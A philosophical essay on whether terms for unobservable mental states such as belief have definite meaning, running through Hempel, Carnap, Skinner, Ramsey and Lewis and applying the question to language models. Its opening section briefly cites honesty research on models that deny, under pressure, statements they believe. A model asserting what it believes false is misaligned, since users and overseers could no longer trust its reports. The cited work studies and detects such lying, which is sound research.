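# The semantic objection to unobservable mental states and the interpretation of neural networks

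## What the semantic objection says

The semantic objection to unobservable mental states concerns the meaning of sentences such as "she believes it will rain" and "the model believes the statement is false", where the model is a large language model (a program trained on text to predict how text continues). People can see her pick up an umbrella and read what the model writes, but they don't observe a belief in either case. According to the objection, a term for an unobservable mental state has no definite meaning unless it can be defined in terms of observables. If it can, the term is unnecessary, because the definition can replace it. The objection comes from the verificationist theory of meaning, which holds that every meaningful expression must be definable in terms of what people can observe.

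With language models the question has become a practical one. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, set out to detect statements that a model makes although it believes them false, and so they had to say when a model believes something. They concede that this is difficult to say in general, and they stipulate. For their purposes a model believes a statement in a given context if any one of three conditions holds:

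- the context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a software tool;
- some pressure or incentive leads the model to deny the statement, but the model very probably affirms it once the researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible;
- the model does well on training text on which it could not do well without "internalizing" that the statement is true.

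The last condition is arguably circular, since internalizing that something is true sounds a good deal like coming to believe it.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, uses a different rule. The testers ask the model about the same proposition three times without pressure, add two indirect questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, and record "no belief" when the answers are inconsistent. Suppose a tool reports that a piece of code failed its test, and the model, asked repeatedly and without pressure, sometimes answers that the code failed and sometimes that it passed. The model then believes that the code failed according to the evidence-in-context condition, but has no belief on the matter according to the MASK rule. Each rule may suit its own purpose, which is presumably what the researchers intended, but anyone who wants to know which verdict is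 correct has to say what would make it correct, given that both sides agree about every word the model wrote.

### The argument in steps

1. A term has meaning only through a link to observation.
2. A mental term either has a full definition in observational terms or it does not.
3. If it has one, the inner state adds nothing, and the term is dispensable.
4. If it has none, the term is indefinite.
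5. So every mental term is either dispensable or indefinite.

Premise 2 is true by logic alone, which leaves premises 1, 3 and 4 to argue about. (The argument is a close relative of the dilemma that Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, built for scientific theories in general: their terms are unnecessary if they do their job, and unnecessary if they do not.)

Premise 1 rests on the idea that a word is meaningful only if there is some difference between using it correctly and using it incorrectly. Churchland (1999), in *Matter and Consciousness*, recounts Wittgenstein's version of this idea. Someone gives meaning to "W" solely by attaching it to a sensation she has now. Later she has a sensation and says "there is another W". She may have misremembered the first one, and if "W" has no connection with anything else, nothing could ever show that she is wrong. Wittgenstein concluded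 that such a word is meaningless. Churchland accepts the example but thinks it proves less than the behaviourists believed. In his view, a term needs systematic connections with other terms, but those can all be terms for other mental states. This weakens premise 1 considerably but does not remove it, since a whole vocabulary with no connection to observation would seem to have the same problem as "W". The defensible version of the premise therefore applies to the vocabulary as a whole, not to each word separately.

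Churchland points out that people can't learn what "belief" means from their own case alone, though that account has some appeal for "pain". There is no limit to the number of different beliefs a person might have, so nobody could learn them one at a time by attending to how each feels, and most of them have no feel of their own. The belief that it will rain is distinguished from the belief that it will snow by the sentence after "that".

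Premise 3 is about explicit definition. An explicit definition states a necessary and sufficient condition for applying a term, in words one already understands. Hempel's example is specific gravity, a body's weight divided by its volume:

s(x) = w(x) / v(x)

The term "specific gravity" lets one state the law that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is less than the liquid's. This law gives the right result for hollow iron spheres and the heavier woods, where the cruder rule "wood floats, iron sinks" gives the wrong one. But one can replace "specific gravity" with "weight divided by volume" and lose nothing. If "belief" had a definition like that, premise 3 would look secure. Even then, "adds nothing" is ambiguous. A term that adds nothing to what one can state or predict may still name something. Bodies do have specific gravities, and Hempel held that a fully defined term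 still has reference (the relation between a word and the thing in the world that it names), provided that the theory it occurs in is true.

With mental terms the difficulty is to get the definition in the first place. The obvious materials are dispositions. A disposition is a property of responding in a certain way if certain conditions arise, as a soluble lump of sugar dissolves if someone drops it in water. The psychologist Edward Tolman and two colleagues proposed a definition of this type for a rat's expecting food at a location L, and Hempel works through it. There are five test conditions: the rat is hungry, it has had training on a certain path, it is now on that path, something blocks the path, and other paths lead away, one of them pointing straight at L. To say that the rat expects food at L is to say that under these conditions it will run down the path that points at L. With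 Q for the expectation, C for the five conditions together and E for the run, the definition is

Qx ↔ (Cx → Ex)

where ↔ means "if and only if" and → is the logician's "if … then", which is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. This has an absurd consequence. Of a rat asleep in its cage, Cx is false, so the conditional counts as true, so the rat expects food at L. Every rat that has never seen the maze expects food at L. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's repair was to move the test conditions to the front:

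Cx → (Qx ↔ Ex)

A rat under the test conditions expects food at L if and only if it runs towards L. The formula does not determine whether a sleeping rat expects food there.

Carnap's formula links "expects food" to observation, so premise 1 is satisfied. Premise 4 requires a link that covers every case. Adding formulas for other test situations fills in more of the term's meaning, but there is no guarantee that the list is ever complete. Whether "expects food" is therefore indefinite, as premise 4 implies, depends on how much explanation a term needs to be intelligible. Hempel thought that there is no binding standard for this and that the answer comes down to one's "philosophical conscience". Some people accept only explicit definitions, while others are content with partial rules.

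Anyone who holds premise 4 in its strict form must call "electron" indefinite as well as "belief", which few people will want to do. Both are theoretical terms, words that a theory introduces to name something not directly observed. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) also counts a term as theoretical if the axioms of a theory determine its meaning.) Carnap (1966), in *Philosophical Foundations of Physics*, maintained that no theoretical term has an explicit definition in observable terms. Physicists instead have correspondence rules, e.g. that the temperature of a gas is proportional to the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, which connect theory with measurement without defining the theoretical words. He wrote that the question "Exactly what is an electron?" has no answer because it is badly phrased, not because electrons are mysterious. A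 more modest objector could say that the rules tying "electron" to instruments are many and exact, while those tying "belief" to conduct are few and loose. This is a fair complaint about psychology, but it makes indefiniteness a matter of degree, and the argument needs a sharp line between definite and indefinite terms.

### Two objections that resemble it

The semantic objection is easily confused with the epistemic objection that nobody can know about states nobody observes, and with the metaphysical objection that there are no such states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* separates similar strands in the debate about unobservables such as electrons. Scientific realists hold that the world science investigates exists independently of minds (the metaphysical part), that statements about unobservables are literally true or false (the semantic part), and that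 good theories yield knowledge of unobservables (the epistemological part). Some opponents of the semantic part hold that claims about unobservables have no literal meaning, and others hold that such claims are indirect ways of talking about observables. These two positions correspond to the two halves of the argument's conclusion.

Both neighbouring objections presuppose that the disputed sentence means something. A sceptic who doubts that anyone can know whether "She believes it will rain" is true must understand the sentence, and so must someone who denies that beliefs exist. Similarly, people can deny that Pegasus exists because they know what a winged horse would be.

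More evidence would also affect the sceptical and semantic objections differently. Suppose the sceptic had a complete record of a person's brain, of what she does, and of what she would do in any circumstances. That should reduce the sceptic's doubt about what she believes. It need not satisfy the semantic objector, because two observers could share the whole record and still disagree about whether she believes it will rain, and the objector wants to know what they would be disagreeing about.

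The questions are still not wholly independent. The philosopher Stephen Stich notes in his chapter *The Theory-Theory* that if "S is in pain" just means that S has a disposition to behave in certain ways, then pain is, trivially, a behavioural disposition. In that case the meaning of the word settles what sort of thing pain is, though other answers about its meaning leave that open.

### Hidden states

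For a trained neural network, we can actually make the complete record. A language model splits text into short pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers. A series of layers then processes these lists, each layer computing new lists from the previous ones using fixed multipliers learned in training. From the last layer's output, the model computes a probability for every piece of text that might come next. A hidden state is the list of numbers (activations) that the network computes at a layer between its input and its output, and "hidden" refers only to that position. Anyone with the network's files and a large enough computer can record all these numbers, and can also overwrite some of them and see how the output changes. Hollinsworth and colleagues write a hidden state as h ∈ ℝᵈ, meaning a list of d real numbers, and use such lists to train a probe, a small separate model that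 predicts a given property from them.

Whether this counts as observing the inside of the network depends on how one uses the word. Carnap remarked that philosophers call "observable" only what the senses perceive directly, such as blue or hard, whereas physicists extend the word to anything they can measure fairly simply, and that the line between observable and unobservable is a matter of convenience. Activations are observable in the physicist's sense. The epistemic objection is therefore much weaker, since no part of the computation is out of reach, but the semantic objection still applies. The recorded activations are not labelled "belief", and a researcher must already have a view about what the word means to apply it to any of them.

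The same issue came up earlier about brains. Verificationists held that meaningful terms must have definitions in observables, yet they defined mental words by behaviour and not by neurology, even though brain states are in principle just as observable. *The Theory-Theory* gives two reasons for this. People with no schooling know what it means to say that an injured man is in pain, and they may not know that they have a nervous system. People also learn mental words from behaviour, because it was the only observable sign their teachers had. Both reasons apply to networks. Plenty of people who have never heard of an activation say that a chatbot believes something, and they learned "believes" from talk about other people. If activations do contribute to the word's meaning, this cannot be because ordinary speakers have them in mind.

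### Four answers

A behavioural definition explains the meaning of "belief" entirely in terms of observable conduct, or dispositions to it, in stated circumstances. Its defenders can accept all four premises and the conclusion, because their definition gives the word a meaning and they never wanted it to refer to an inner state behind the conduct.

On a role definition, a belief is whatever state has the causes and effects that a given theory assigns to beliefs. This idea underlies functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the doctrine that a state's function in a cognitive system, not what it is made of, makes it a thought or a desire. Defenders of role definitions reject premise 4. They accept that "belief" has no full definition in observational terms, but hold that its place in the theory makes it definite. A Ramsey sentence, which replaces the theoretical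 terms with variables, can display that place.

Under a hidden-nature definition, "belief" names whatever inner kind lies behind the sample cases of believing, even if no one yet knows what that kind is. This answer rejects premise 1, at least if the premise requires observation to supply the meaning, because observation only picks out the samples, and their underlying nature determines what else the word applies to. The phrase "black-box essentialist" describes this family of definitions but is not the name of an established school. A black box is a system known only from outside, and an essentialist holds that members of a kind share an underlying nature.

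The remaining answer does not define belief in terms of an inner state. Its milder form is interpretationism, which *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) cites without endorsing. On this view, a system has a belief if attributing it is part of a good enough rational interpretation of what the system does. Interpretationists therefore reject premise 3's claim that the term is dispensable merely because no separate inner state corresponds to it. Eliminativists, by contrast, hold that "belief" names nothing and that science should drop the term. They can accept every premise, although they usually argue that the everyday theory of the mind is false, not that its words lack meaning.

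## The case for defining mental terms by behaviour

Interest in defining mental terms by behaviour came partly from the failure of introspection as a laboratory method. Wilhelm Wundt and the psychologists who followed him trained observers to report on their own experience, and hoped to sort it into basic elements as chemists had done with matter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, the programme failed mainly because laboratories could not reproduce one another's results. For instance, their observers could not agree on whether there are thoughts without imagery. Meanwhile, Ivan Pavlov was finding laws about when a dog salivates at the sound of a bell, and anyone could measure the saliva. In 1913 the American psychologist John B. Watson proposed that psychology should study behaviour instead of consciousness.

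Watson's proposal concerned method, but a behavioural definition goes further and makes a claim about what mental words mean. The argument for it does not depend on how well people can introspect. Parents teach children the word "toothache" and correct them when they misuse it. They could do neither if only the child could tell when the word applied. So the conditions for using it correctly must be public, and a full statement of those conditions would give the word's whole meaning. Behaviourists of this kind accept that people have toothaches and beliefs and can often know about each other's. Such knowledge is hard to explain if the words name something unobservable.

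### Hempel, Bridgman and Skinner

Hempel gave the purest version in a 1935 essay, *The Logical Analysis of Psychology*. It rests on a principle, stated by Carnap (1936) in *Testability and Meaning*, that two sentences have the same meaning if we would have to take them as true under the same conditions. Hempel applied it to "Paul has a toothache". To check this sentence, we might observe that Paul weeps and holds his jaw, that he answers "I have a toothache" when asked what is wrong, that he has a decayed tooth with exposed pulp, that his blood pressure and reactions have changed in certain ways, and that certain processes are going on in his nervous system. For Hempel, the toothache sentence abbreviates these physical test sentences. The last few are not about behaviour in the ordinary sense, so his translation was broader than the purely behavioural definitions that other verificationists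 favoured.

The physicist Percy Bridgman had a different worry, which arose from special relativity. In that theory, whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on the motion of the observer. Bridgman thought physicists had overlooked this because they had never asked how one would establish that distant events are simultaneous. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he therefore identified a concept with the set of operations by which people apply it. This view, called operationism, implies that length measured with a rod and length measured with light signals are strictly two concepts, even if the numbers agree wherever both methods work. The strict form of operationism that Hempel discusses requires every term to have an explicit definition that names a test and an observable response. Tolman's definition of a rat's expecting food seems at first to have this form.

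Strict operationism makes it awkward to improve a test. If "intelligence" means a score on a test that requires reading, a psychologist who wants to study intelligence in infants or animals must drop the definition and adopt an incompatible one. Hempel saw no logical fault in this, since people may change their definitions. But he observed that scientists usually treat a new test as detecting another symptom of the thing they were already studying, which leads them to look for more.

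The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought operationists had asked the wrong question. In *The operational analysis of psychological terms*, Skinner (1945) judged their main contributions negative, largely because they had confused logical theories of reference with empirical accounts of language. He treated the use of a word as behaviour to be explained. In a passage of the paper from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, he asks under what stimulating conditions people emit a term and, more importantly, why each condition controls that response. He answered the second question by appealing to reinforcement, since the people around a speaker reward the word in some circumstances and not in others. For example, a child with a swollen gum cries, and a parent supplies the word "toothache". Later the child says "toothache" when nobody can see anything wrong. Skinner could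 accept that a private stimulus now prompts the word, because public training had established the connection.

In another extract from the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner therefore refused to join logicians in calling a definition a "rule for the use of a term". He also did not want to translate the old vocabulary. In the same Foundation chapter, he recalled that by the time Bridgman's book came out, most of the early behaviourists had begun to see that psychology did not need new definitions of subjective concepts, which he called "explanatory fictions".

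Hempel would have explained "believes" by giving another sentence with the same truth conditions, Bridgman by giving a procedure, and Skinner by describing a history of training. The semantic objection requires a definition that can replace the word, and only the first two approaches could provide one. Skinner's account might be entirely right about why people say "she believes it will rain" without settling what would make the sentence true. Sailors who saw whales used to say "fish", for example, and they were wrong. Skinner would presumably have answered that what makes a sentence true is a logician's question. But the semantic objection is about that question, so the rest of the case depends on whether anyone can produce the definitions.

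### Things that nobody tests

Read as an explicit definition, Tolman's formula had the result that every sleeping rat expects food. Tolman and his colleagues did not mean it that way. In their next sentence, as Hempel notes, they add that a rat does not expect food at L if, under the same conditions, it will not run down the path pointing there, and the two sentences together leave untested rats undecided. The explicit form is still tempting, and Carnap used a burnt match to show what is wrong with it. Let W(x,t) mean that somebody puts x into water at time t, and D(x,t) that x dissolves at t. The natural definition of "soluble in water" is

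Soluble(x) ↔ for every t, (W(x,t) → D(x,t))

Now take a wooden match that burnt up completely yesterday.

1. Nobody ever put the match into water, and nobody ever will, so W is false of it at every time.
2. A conditional with a false first part counts as true, so "if it is in water at t, it dissolves at t" is true of the match at every time.
3. By the definition, the match was soluble in water.
4. But it was made of wood, and wood is not soluble in water.

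The trouble is that "if tested, then responds" amounts to "either not tested, or responds". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* points out that a similar definition of "magnetic" makes a brown cow magnetic, as long as no small iron object is near it. The result is worse for belief. If believing something means saying "yes" if asked about it, then a man whom nobody ever asks about the weather believes both that it will rain tomorrow and that it will not.

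An obvious remedy is to say that a thing is soluble if it *would* dissolve if someone put it in water. In 1952 Hempel called this remedy "a program, rather than a solution" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), because nobody had explained such conditionals satisfactorily. Logicians have since given precise accounts of them in terms of possible worlds, so his reason now carries less weight, but there are other reasons for doubt. Schlosser reviews several counterexamples in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, including one about a fragile glass guarded by a sorcerer. If anyone struck the glass, the sorcerer would instantly change its structure and it would not break, yet it is still fragile. Ordinary beliefs raise the same problem, since an employee who thinks her manager incompetent may well say the opposite if the manager asks.

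Carnap's own remedy was the formula with the test conditions at the front, which he called a reduction sentence. For "soluble" it is

for every x and t, W(x,t) → (Soluble(x) ↔ D(x,t))

If somebody puts a thing into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This sentence leaves open whether the match is soluble, which is better than falsely implying that it is. Carnap then shows how we can extend the word's meaning by adding a law, such as that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Since other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve, the match was insoluble too. If no sample of a substance has ever been in water, its solubility remains undetermined, though further laws may settle some of these cases. Scientists discover such laws in cases where the word already has a meaning, and then decide to apply them in cases where it had none.

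Carnap concedes that a term introduced by a reduction sentence usually cannot be eliminated, because sentences containing it cannot be translated into sentences containing only the earlier terms. The semantic objector wanted either to define "belief" in a way that makes the term dispensable or to show that it is meaningless, and a reduction sentence does neither.

There is a second price, which matters more once a term has several tests. Let Q be the property that somebody wants to introduce. Carnap allows a pair of sentences, one for applying the term and one for withholding it:

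C₁ → (E₁ → Q)

C₂ → (E₂ → not-Q)

Here C₁ and C₂ are test conditions and E₁ and E₂ are results. Together the two sentences imply that nothing ever satisfies C₁, E₁, C₂ and E₂ at once, because such a thing would both have Q and lack it. This is a claim about the world that observation could refute. Physicists measure the strength of an electric current by the heat it produces in a wire, the movement of a magnetic needle or the amount of silver it deposits from a solution. When they treat these as tests of one quantity, they assume that the results will agree.

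Hollinsworth and colleagues' evidence condition and the MASK rule are a pair of this kind. The evidence condition is for applying "believes" to a language model, and the MASK rule is for withholding it. Anyone who adopts both as partial definitions of the word must predict that models never waver about a statement when they have clear evidence for it in front of them. If a model wavers about the failed code, the prediction is false, and one must give up a rule, treat it as only a fallible sign of belief, or follow Bridgman and accept that there are two concepts.

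### The umbrella

Even a good set of reduction sentences may suit "soluble" better than "believes". Hempel reports that Carnap later came to distinguish theoretical terms from terms for pure dispositions. If a thing is under the test conditions for a pure disposition and fails to respond, it lacks the disposition. A test for a theoretical term, however, counts only if nothing interferes. For example, a magnetic needle near a wire shows whether there is a current, unless there is a magnetic storm. Much of what interferes with tests for belief is mental, which is the source of the objection that Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both made in 1957.

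A woman is about to go out. A first attempt at a definition might be that she believes it will rain if and only if she is disposed to take an umbrella. But she may like getting wet, so the definition needs the clause "if she wants to stay dry". This is another mental term, and the behaviourist owes a definition of it as well. Does she want to stay dry? One sign is that she takes an umbrella, though only if she believes it will rain. With B for the belief, W for the want and U for taking the umbrella, the two definitions are

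B ↔ (W → U)

W ↔ (B → U)

Putting the second into the first gives B ↔ ((B → U) → U), and B is still on the right-hand side. If → is the logician's conditional, it is possible to work out exactly what the pair allows. If she takes the umbrella, she has both the belief and the want. If she leaves it at home, she has one without the other: either she expects rain and does not mind it, or she minds rain and does not expect any. Nothing in the definitions determines which. (They also rule out a person who neither expects rain nor minds it, which is absurd, but that is the fault of the conditional again.)

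Observing more of a person's behaviour is of limited help in identifying her beliefs. If we ask her whether it will rain, her answer is evidence of what she believes if she wants to tell the truth, understands the question, and has no reason to think we are teasing her. Schlosser argues that a more careful definition can't treat these complications as mere exceptions. A belief, by its nature, leads to different actions when combined with different desires, so an account that left desires out would not be an account of belief.

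Behaviourists have several replies, one of which is to treat dispositions as basic instead of analysing them into conditionals. The woman is then disposed to say that it will rain even when she has a motive to keep quiet, just as a glass in bubble wrap is still fragile. This deals with the counterexamples but, as Schlosser says, leaves out the connection between belief and desire.

Hempel provides a better reply, though he did not design it for this purpose. He allows a theory to have an interpretative system, a finite set of sentences that connect theoretical terms with terms people already understand. The system need not give a condition for each theoretical term separately, and may give conditions only for expressions that contain several of them, such as "if she believes it will rain, wants to stay dry and has an umbrella to hand, she takes it". This sentence isn't circular, because it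 does not purport to define "believes" or "wants". It connects them jointly with behaviour, which is perhaps the only connection with behaviour they have. But a behaviourist who accepts this reply has given up translating each mental statement into a behavioural one, since "she believes it will rain" no longer has a behavioural equivalent of its own.

Schlosser's bolder reply appeals to the causal bases of dispositions. A causal basis is an intrinsic property that combines with the stimulus to bring about the response, such as the molecular structure that makes a glass fragile. Causal bases can interfere with one another. For example, a man disposed to fall asleep when tired may stay awake because he has drunk too much coffee. In the umbrella case, one might therefore posit two internal states, x and y, such that dark clouds and bad forecasts tend to produce x, soaked clothes tend to strengthen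 y, and x and y together tend to make her take an umbrella. She believes it will rain if and only if she is in x. This definition contains no mental words. David Lewis used this device in support of functionalism, and Schlosser argues that behaviourists may use it too.

It does remove the circle, but the result may not be behaviourism. Schlosser thinks it is, because behaviourists can accept inner states as the bases of dispositions and need only deny that those states represent anything. But a definition wholly in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave cannot include x and y. Once causal relations among inner states help to fix what "believes" means, the definition is very close to a role definition.

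Schlosser rejects behaviourism on two grounds other than circularity. First, someone may intend to move to another town before she has any idea how to go about it, and there is then no particular thing she is disposed to do. This seems a little hasty, since she is presumably disposed to look at advertisements for flats sooner or later, but it is hard to see how anyone could list all such conduct without mentioning her aim. His second objection is that silent speech happens at a particular time, so it is an event and not merely a disposition, yet it is not overt behaviour either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watson speculated that thinking is talking to oneself too quietly to be heard, which would answer this objection. Skinner's private stimuli may also leave room for silent speech. Both answers rely on something that other people do not ordinarily observe, which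 is a considerable concession for a behaviourist to make.

### The theoretician's dilemma and Craig's theorem

Suppose that nobody can define "believes" in terms of behaviour. It might still be possible to do without the word, by replacing the whole theory in which it occurs. This is the possibility that Hempel examines with the theoretician's dilemma. The half of it that needs an argument is that a theory's terms and principles are unnecessary even if they serve their purpose. If they do serve it, they establish definite connections among observable phenomena, and a law that links those phenomena directly could then take their place. The psychologist Clark Hull asked why, given a secure chain of equations leading from observable conditions to observable conditions, anyone should "use several equations where one would do". (Skinner similarly held that inner causes are dispensable links in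 a chain.)

For this to be more than a slogan, the direct laws have to exist. A theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1953 guarantees that in a sense they do. Take a theory T together with its interpretative sentences, and divide its vocabulary into theoretical terms and basic terms. As Hempel states the theorem, it requires the following:

- a mechanical procedure can decide, in a finite number of steps, whether any given expression is one of the theory's primitive terms, and whether any given sentence is one of its postulates;
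- a mechanical procedure can decide whether a term is theoretical or basic;
- a mechanical procedure can decide whether a given finite sequence of expressions is a valid deduction.

There is then a general method for constructing a second theory, T_B, that contains only the basic terms. Its theorems are exactly the theorems of T that contain no theoretical terms.

T_B replaces everything in T that mentions a theoretical term, and it preserves every deduction from one basic sentence to another. If T and the observation O₁ together imply the observation O₂, then T alone implies the conditional O₁ → O₂. This conditional contains only basic terms, so it is a theorem of T_B, and anyone who observes O₁ can use T_B to deduce O₂.

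The method's drawback comes from how it finds its postulates. A machine can list the theorems of T by generating every valid deduction from the postulates, and can keep only those without theoretical terms. But this doesn't provide a way to decide whether a given sentence is on the list, because one might wait forever for it to appear. In the usual textbook version of Craig's construction, the logician keeps the first theorem on the list, replaces the second with two copies of itself joined by "and", the third with three copies, and so on. To find out whether a sentence is a postulate, one then counts the copies and runs the machine that far. This method works for any theory that meets the conditions, but it gives no insight into any of them. Craig himself remarked that such postulates "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". Every basic theorem becomes a postulate in some form,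 so the list is infinite even where a few postulates would have been enough. For some theories no finite set of basic postulates would be enough, and there is no general procedure for identifying those theories.

Craig's theorem may not even apply to everyday psychology. Hempel notes an important exception for theories whose rules of application always remain somewhat vague and never become definite sentences. The rules by which people connect beliefs with conduct seem to be of this kind. A behaviourist who wants to use the theorem to replace the word "believes" would first have to state these rules exactly, and nobody has done this.

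Hempel's own answer was that theories have uses besides deduction. He illustrated this with a small made-up theory of white phosphorus. Five of its sentences give observable signs of white phosphorus: it smells like garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin. The sixth states that white phosphorus has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and the seventh states that anything with this ignition temperature bursts into flame when the air around it is warmer than that. "White phosphorus" and "ignition temperature of 30°C" are the theoretical terms.

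This theory doesn't let us deduce any observation from other observations. The five signs are necessary for being white phosphorus but not sufficient, so an object with all five might still be something else. Craig's replacement therefore contains only truths of logic and has no empirical content. But a chemist can use the original theory. When she finds an object with all five signs, she concludes that it is probably white phosphorus and predicts that it will catch fire in a warm room. Her first step is inductive and uses the theoretical term "white phosphorus".

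Belief is plausibly in the same position. A woman may read the forecast, look at the sky and move her washing indoors, and still not take an umbrella. People can reasonably predict that she will take one, but they do so by first concluding that she expects rain. If none of the links is strict, Craig's version of the theory will contain little or nothing.

Other philosophers disagreed about this argument, and it does have a gap. Someone could make the same prediction from a sentence that uses only basic terms and doesn't mention phosphorus: "Things with these five signs will probably catch fire in air warmer than 30°C." But until someone has warmed such an object, the theory is the only reason to accept that sentence, so the theory is still needed to arrive at the prediction.

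Hempel also defended theoretical terms on grounds of economy and fertility. A few postulates that use them can organise what would otherwise be an endless list, and they suggest new connections to look for. He also reported Hull's own argument against the direct laws. If a rat's behaviour today depends on training it had weeks ago, a law that links the two directly treats events that ended long ago as the cause of present behaviour. Hull found this hard to believe, so he assumed a present "habit strength" in between. Hempel concluded that the dilemma rests on the false premise that a theory's only purpose is to establish deductive connections among observations. This answers the charge that theoretical terms serve no purpose. But a behaviourist can still hold that "belief" is useful for prediction and names nothing, because the argument established only that such terms are useful.

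### The dispute over the observational vocabulary

All of this assumes that observational and theoretical terms form two separate vocabularies. In *What Theories Are Not* (1962), Hilary Putnam argued that this division is misconceived. If an observation term is one that applies only to observable things, there are hardly any. Even "red" doesn't qualify, because Newton used it to describe particles of light too small to see, and people understood him. Many terms that come from theories, such as "satellite", apply to things people can see. Scientists also use theoretical terms to report what they observe. Putnam concluded that there is no special problem about how theoretical terms get their meaning, and that people learn them as they learn other words, with the help of words they already know.

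The attack weakens the semantic objection more than it weakens the dilemma. Lutz (2024), in *On Hempel on Hempel*, shows that Hempel's main arguments do not need strictly observational terms. Hempel requires only that people already understand the basic terms. These can come from an earlier theory, as the wavelengths of light did when Niels Bohr set out to explain the spectrum of hydrogen. Hempel is willing to count even "hungry" and "tired" as basic terms, because observers agree so well in using them. Craig's theorem also applies wherever the line between basic and other terms is drawn, provided that there is a mechanical way to tell which side a term is on. According to Lutz, the one exception is the claim that disposition terms are indefinable, which specifically concerns observation terms.

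Terms can get their meaning from sources other than observation, so the first premise of the semantic objection has to become something like "a term has meaning only through a link to terms we already understand". Hardly anyone would deny this, and it poses little threat to "believes", because people can explain "believes" using words they already understand, such as "wants", "hopes" and "says".

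That can't satisfy a behaviourist, whose project was to define mental terms using only non-mental ones, and it is not obvious which kind the words for conduct are. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tolman described behaviour in large meaningful units such as kicking a ball, because he thought that the flexing of individual muscles was too far removed from what psychologists perceive and want to explain. But to kick a ball, as opposed to hitting it accidentally with one's foot, is to do something on purpose. The problem is greater with "asserts", because a person who asserts something presents it as true, whereas a parrot only makes the sounds. For a language model, a definition of belief could avoid circularity by starting from the fact that the model produced the words "the code failed". If the definition starts instead from what the model asserts, whoever applies it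 has already begun to interpret the text.

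## Defining a mental state by its role in a theory

Behavioural definitions failed in the umbrella case because a belief leads to particular behaviour only in combination with a desire. Defenders of role definitions therefore define beliefs and desires together. They write down what people assume about how these states arise and what they cause together, and define them as whatever states fit that description. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had the basic idea in 1929, and Carnap developed it in the 1950s. David Lewis set out the general method in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and applied it to the mind in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972).

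### A theory with two inner states

Lewis's device of two internal states, which Schlosser borrowed for behaviourism, amounts to a very small theory. With B for the woman's believing that it will rain and W for her wanting to stay dry, it has four lines:

- dark clouds in front of her open eyes cause her to be in B;
- a soaking causes her to be in W;
- if she is in both B and W when she goes out, they cause her to take an umbrella;
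- neither B nor W causes her to take one without the other.

A serious theory would need "tends to" in every line and a great many more lines, but the method would be the same. Join the four lines with "and", and let T[B, W] stand for the result. Now replace the names B and W with the variables x and y. Any pair of states that makes T[x, y] true is a realisation of the theory, and the Ramsey sentence asserts only that there is one:

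∃x ∃y T[x, y]

In words, there is a state that dark clouds produce and a state that soakings produce, and the two together, but neither alone, make her take an umbrella. This Ramsey sentence contains no mental words, but it has exactly the same consequences as the original theory among those that can be stated without such words. Anyone who used the theory to predict from clouds and soakings whether she would take an umbrella can therefore use the Ramsey sentence instead. Craig's construction also preserved those consequences, but it required an endless list of postulates and removed all mention of inner states. The Ramsey sentence is about as short as the theory and still implies that the woman has inner states of some sort.

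The Carnap sentence brings the names back:

∃x ∃y T[x, y] → T[B, W]

If any pair of states realises the theory, B and W are such a pair. Someone who thinks that nothing inside the woman fits the theory can accept this conditional, because it specifies only what the words name if they name anything. The Ramsey and Carnap sentences together are equivalent to the original theory, so Carnap could divide a theory into a part that makes a claim about the world and a part that gives the meaning of its terms. Psillos (2000), in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*, recounts that Carnap presented the Ramsey sentence in 1955 as a recent idea of his own. He later read the rest of Hempel's essay on the theoretician's dilemma, found a reference to Ramsey, looked up the passage and saw that he had underlined it himself.

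Two different pairs of states might both realise the theory, and in that case the Carnap sentence does not determine which pair B and W name. Carnap was content with this. In a lecture of 1959 he defined theoretical terms by means of an operator, ε, that selects an arbitrary representative of whatever fits a description. According to Psillos, he valued the looseness because physicists want to be free to add postulates later. Lewis disliked it, since people seem to understand the terms of a true theory without making any arbitrary choice. He required the realisation to be unique:

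B = the x such that, for some y, the pair (x, y) realises T and no other pair does

W = the y such that, for some x, the pair (x, y) realises T and no other pair does

These definitions are not circular. The definition of B mentions a second state, y, only as something that soakings produce and that works together with x. A reader can understand it without knowing what wanting is or whether the woman wants anything. The circularity arose because the behaviourist defined the two words one at a time.

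Without the lines about clouds and soakings, the theory would imply only that B and W jointly cause her to take an umbrella and that neither does so alone. If the pair (s, t) fits that description, so does (t, s). There could then never be exactly one realisation, and by Lewis's rule neither "B" nor "W" would name anything. The behaviourist's two umbrella formulas had the same symmetry, so they could not distinguish a woman who expects rain and does not mind it from one who minds rain and does not expect any.

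Lewis illustrated the method with a detective who gathers everyone in the drawing room of a country house and announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. Nobody has used these three names before, and the listeners learn what they mean from the story alone. Suppose they then discover that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people. They have to conclude that X is Plum. Lewis thought that people would one day identify mental states with brain states by the same reasoning:

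1. The belief that it will rain is the state that occupies a certain role (by the definition of the words).
2. Neural state N is the state that occupies that role (by physiology).
3. So the belief that it will rain is neural state N.

Many philosophers had supposed that scientists would adopt such an identity because it made their theories simpler. Lewis instead deduces it, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the identity. The same should hold for a machine. If a theory describes a machine's internal states only by what causes them and what they make the machine do next, then engineers with a complete account of the mechanism can work out which physical states fit the description. They may find more than one set of states that fits, and some philosophers think that Ramsey sentences are so easily satisfied as to be nearly trivial.

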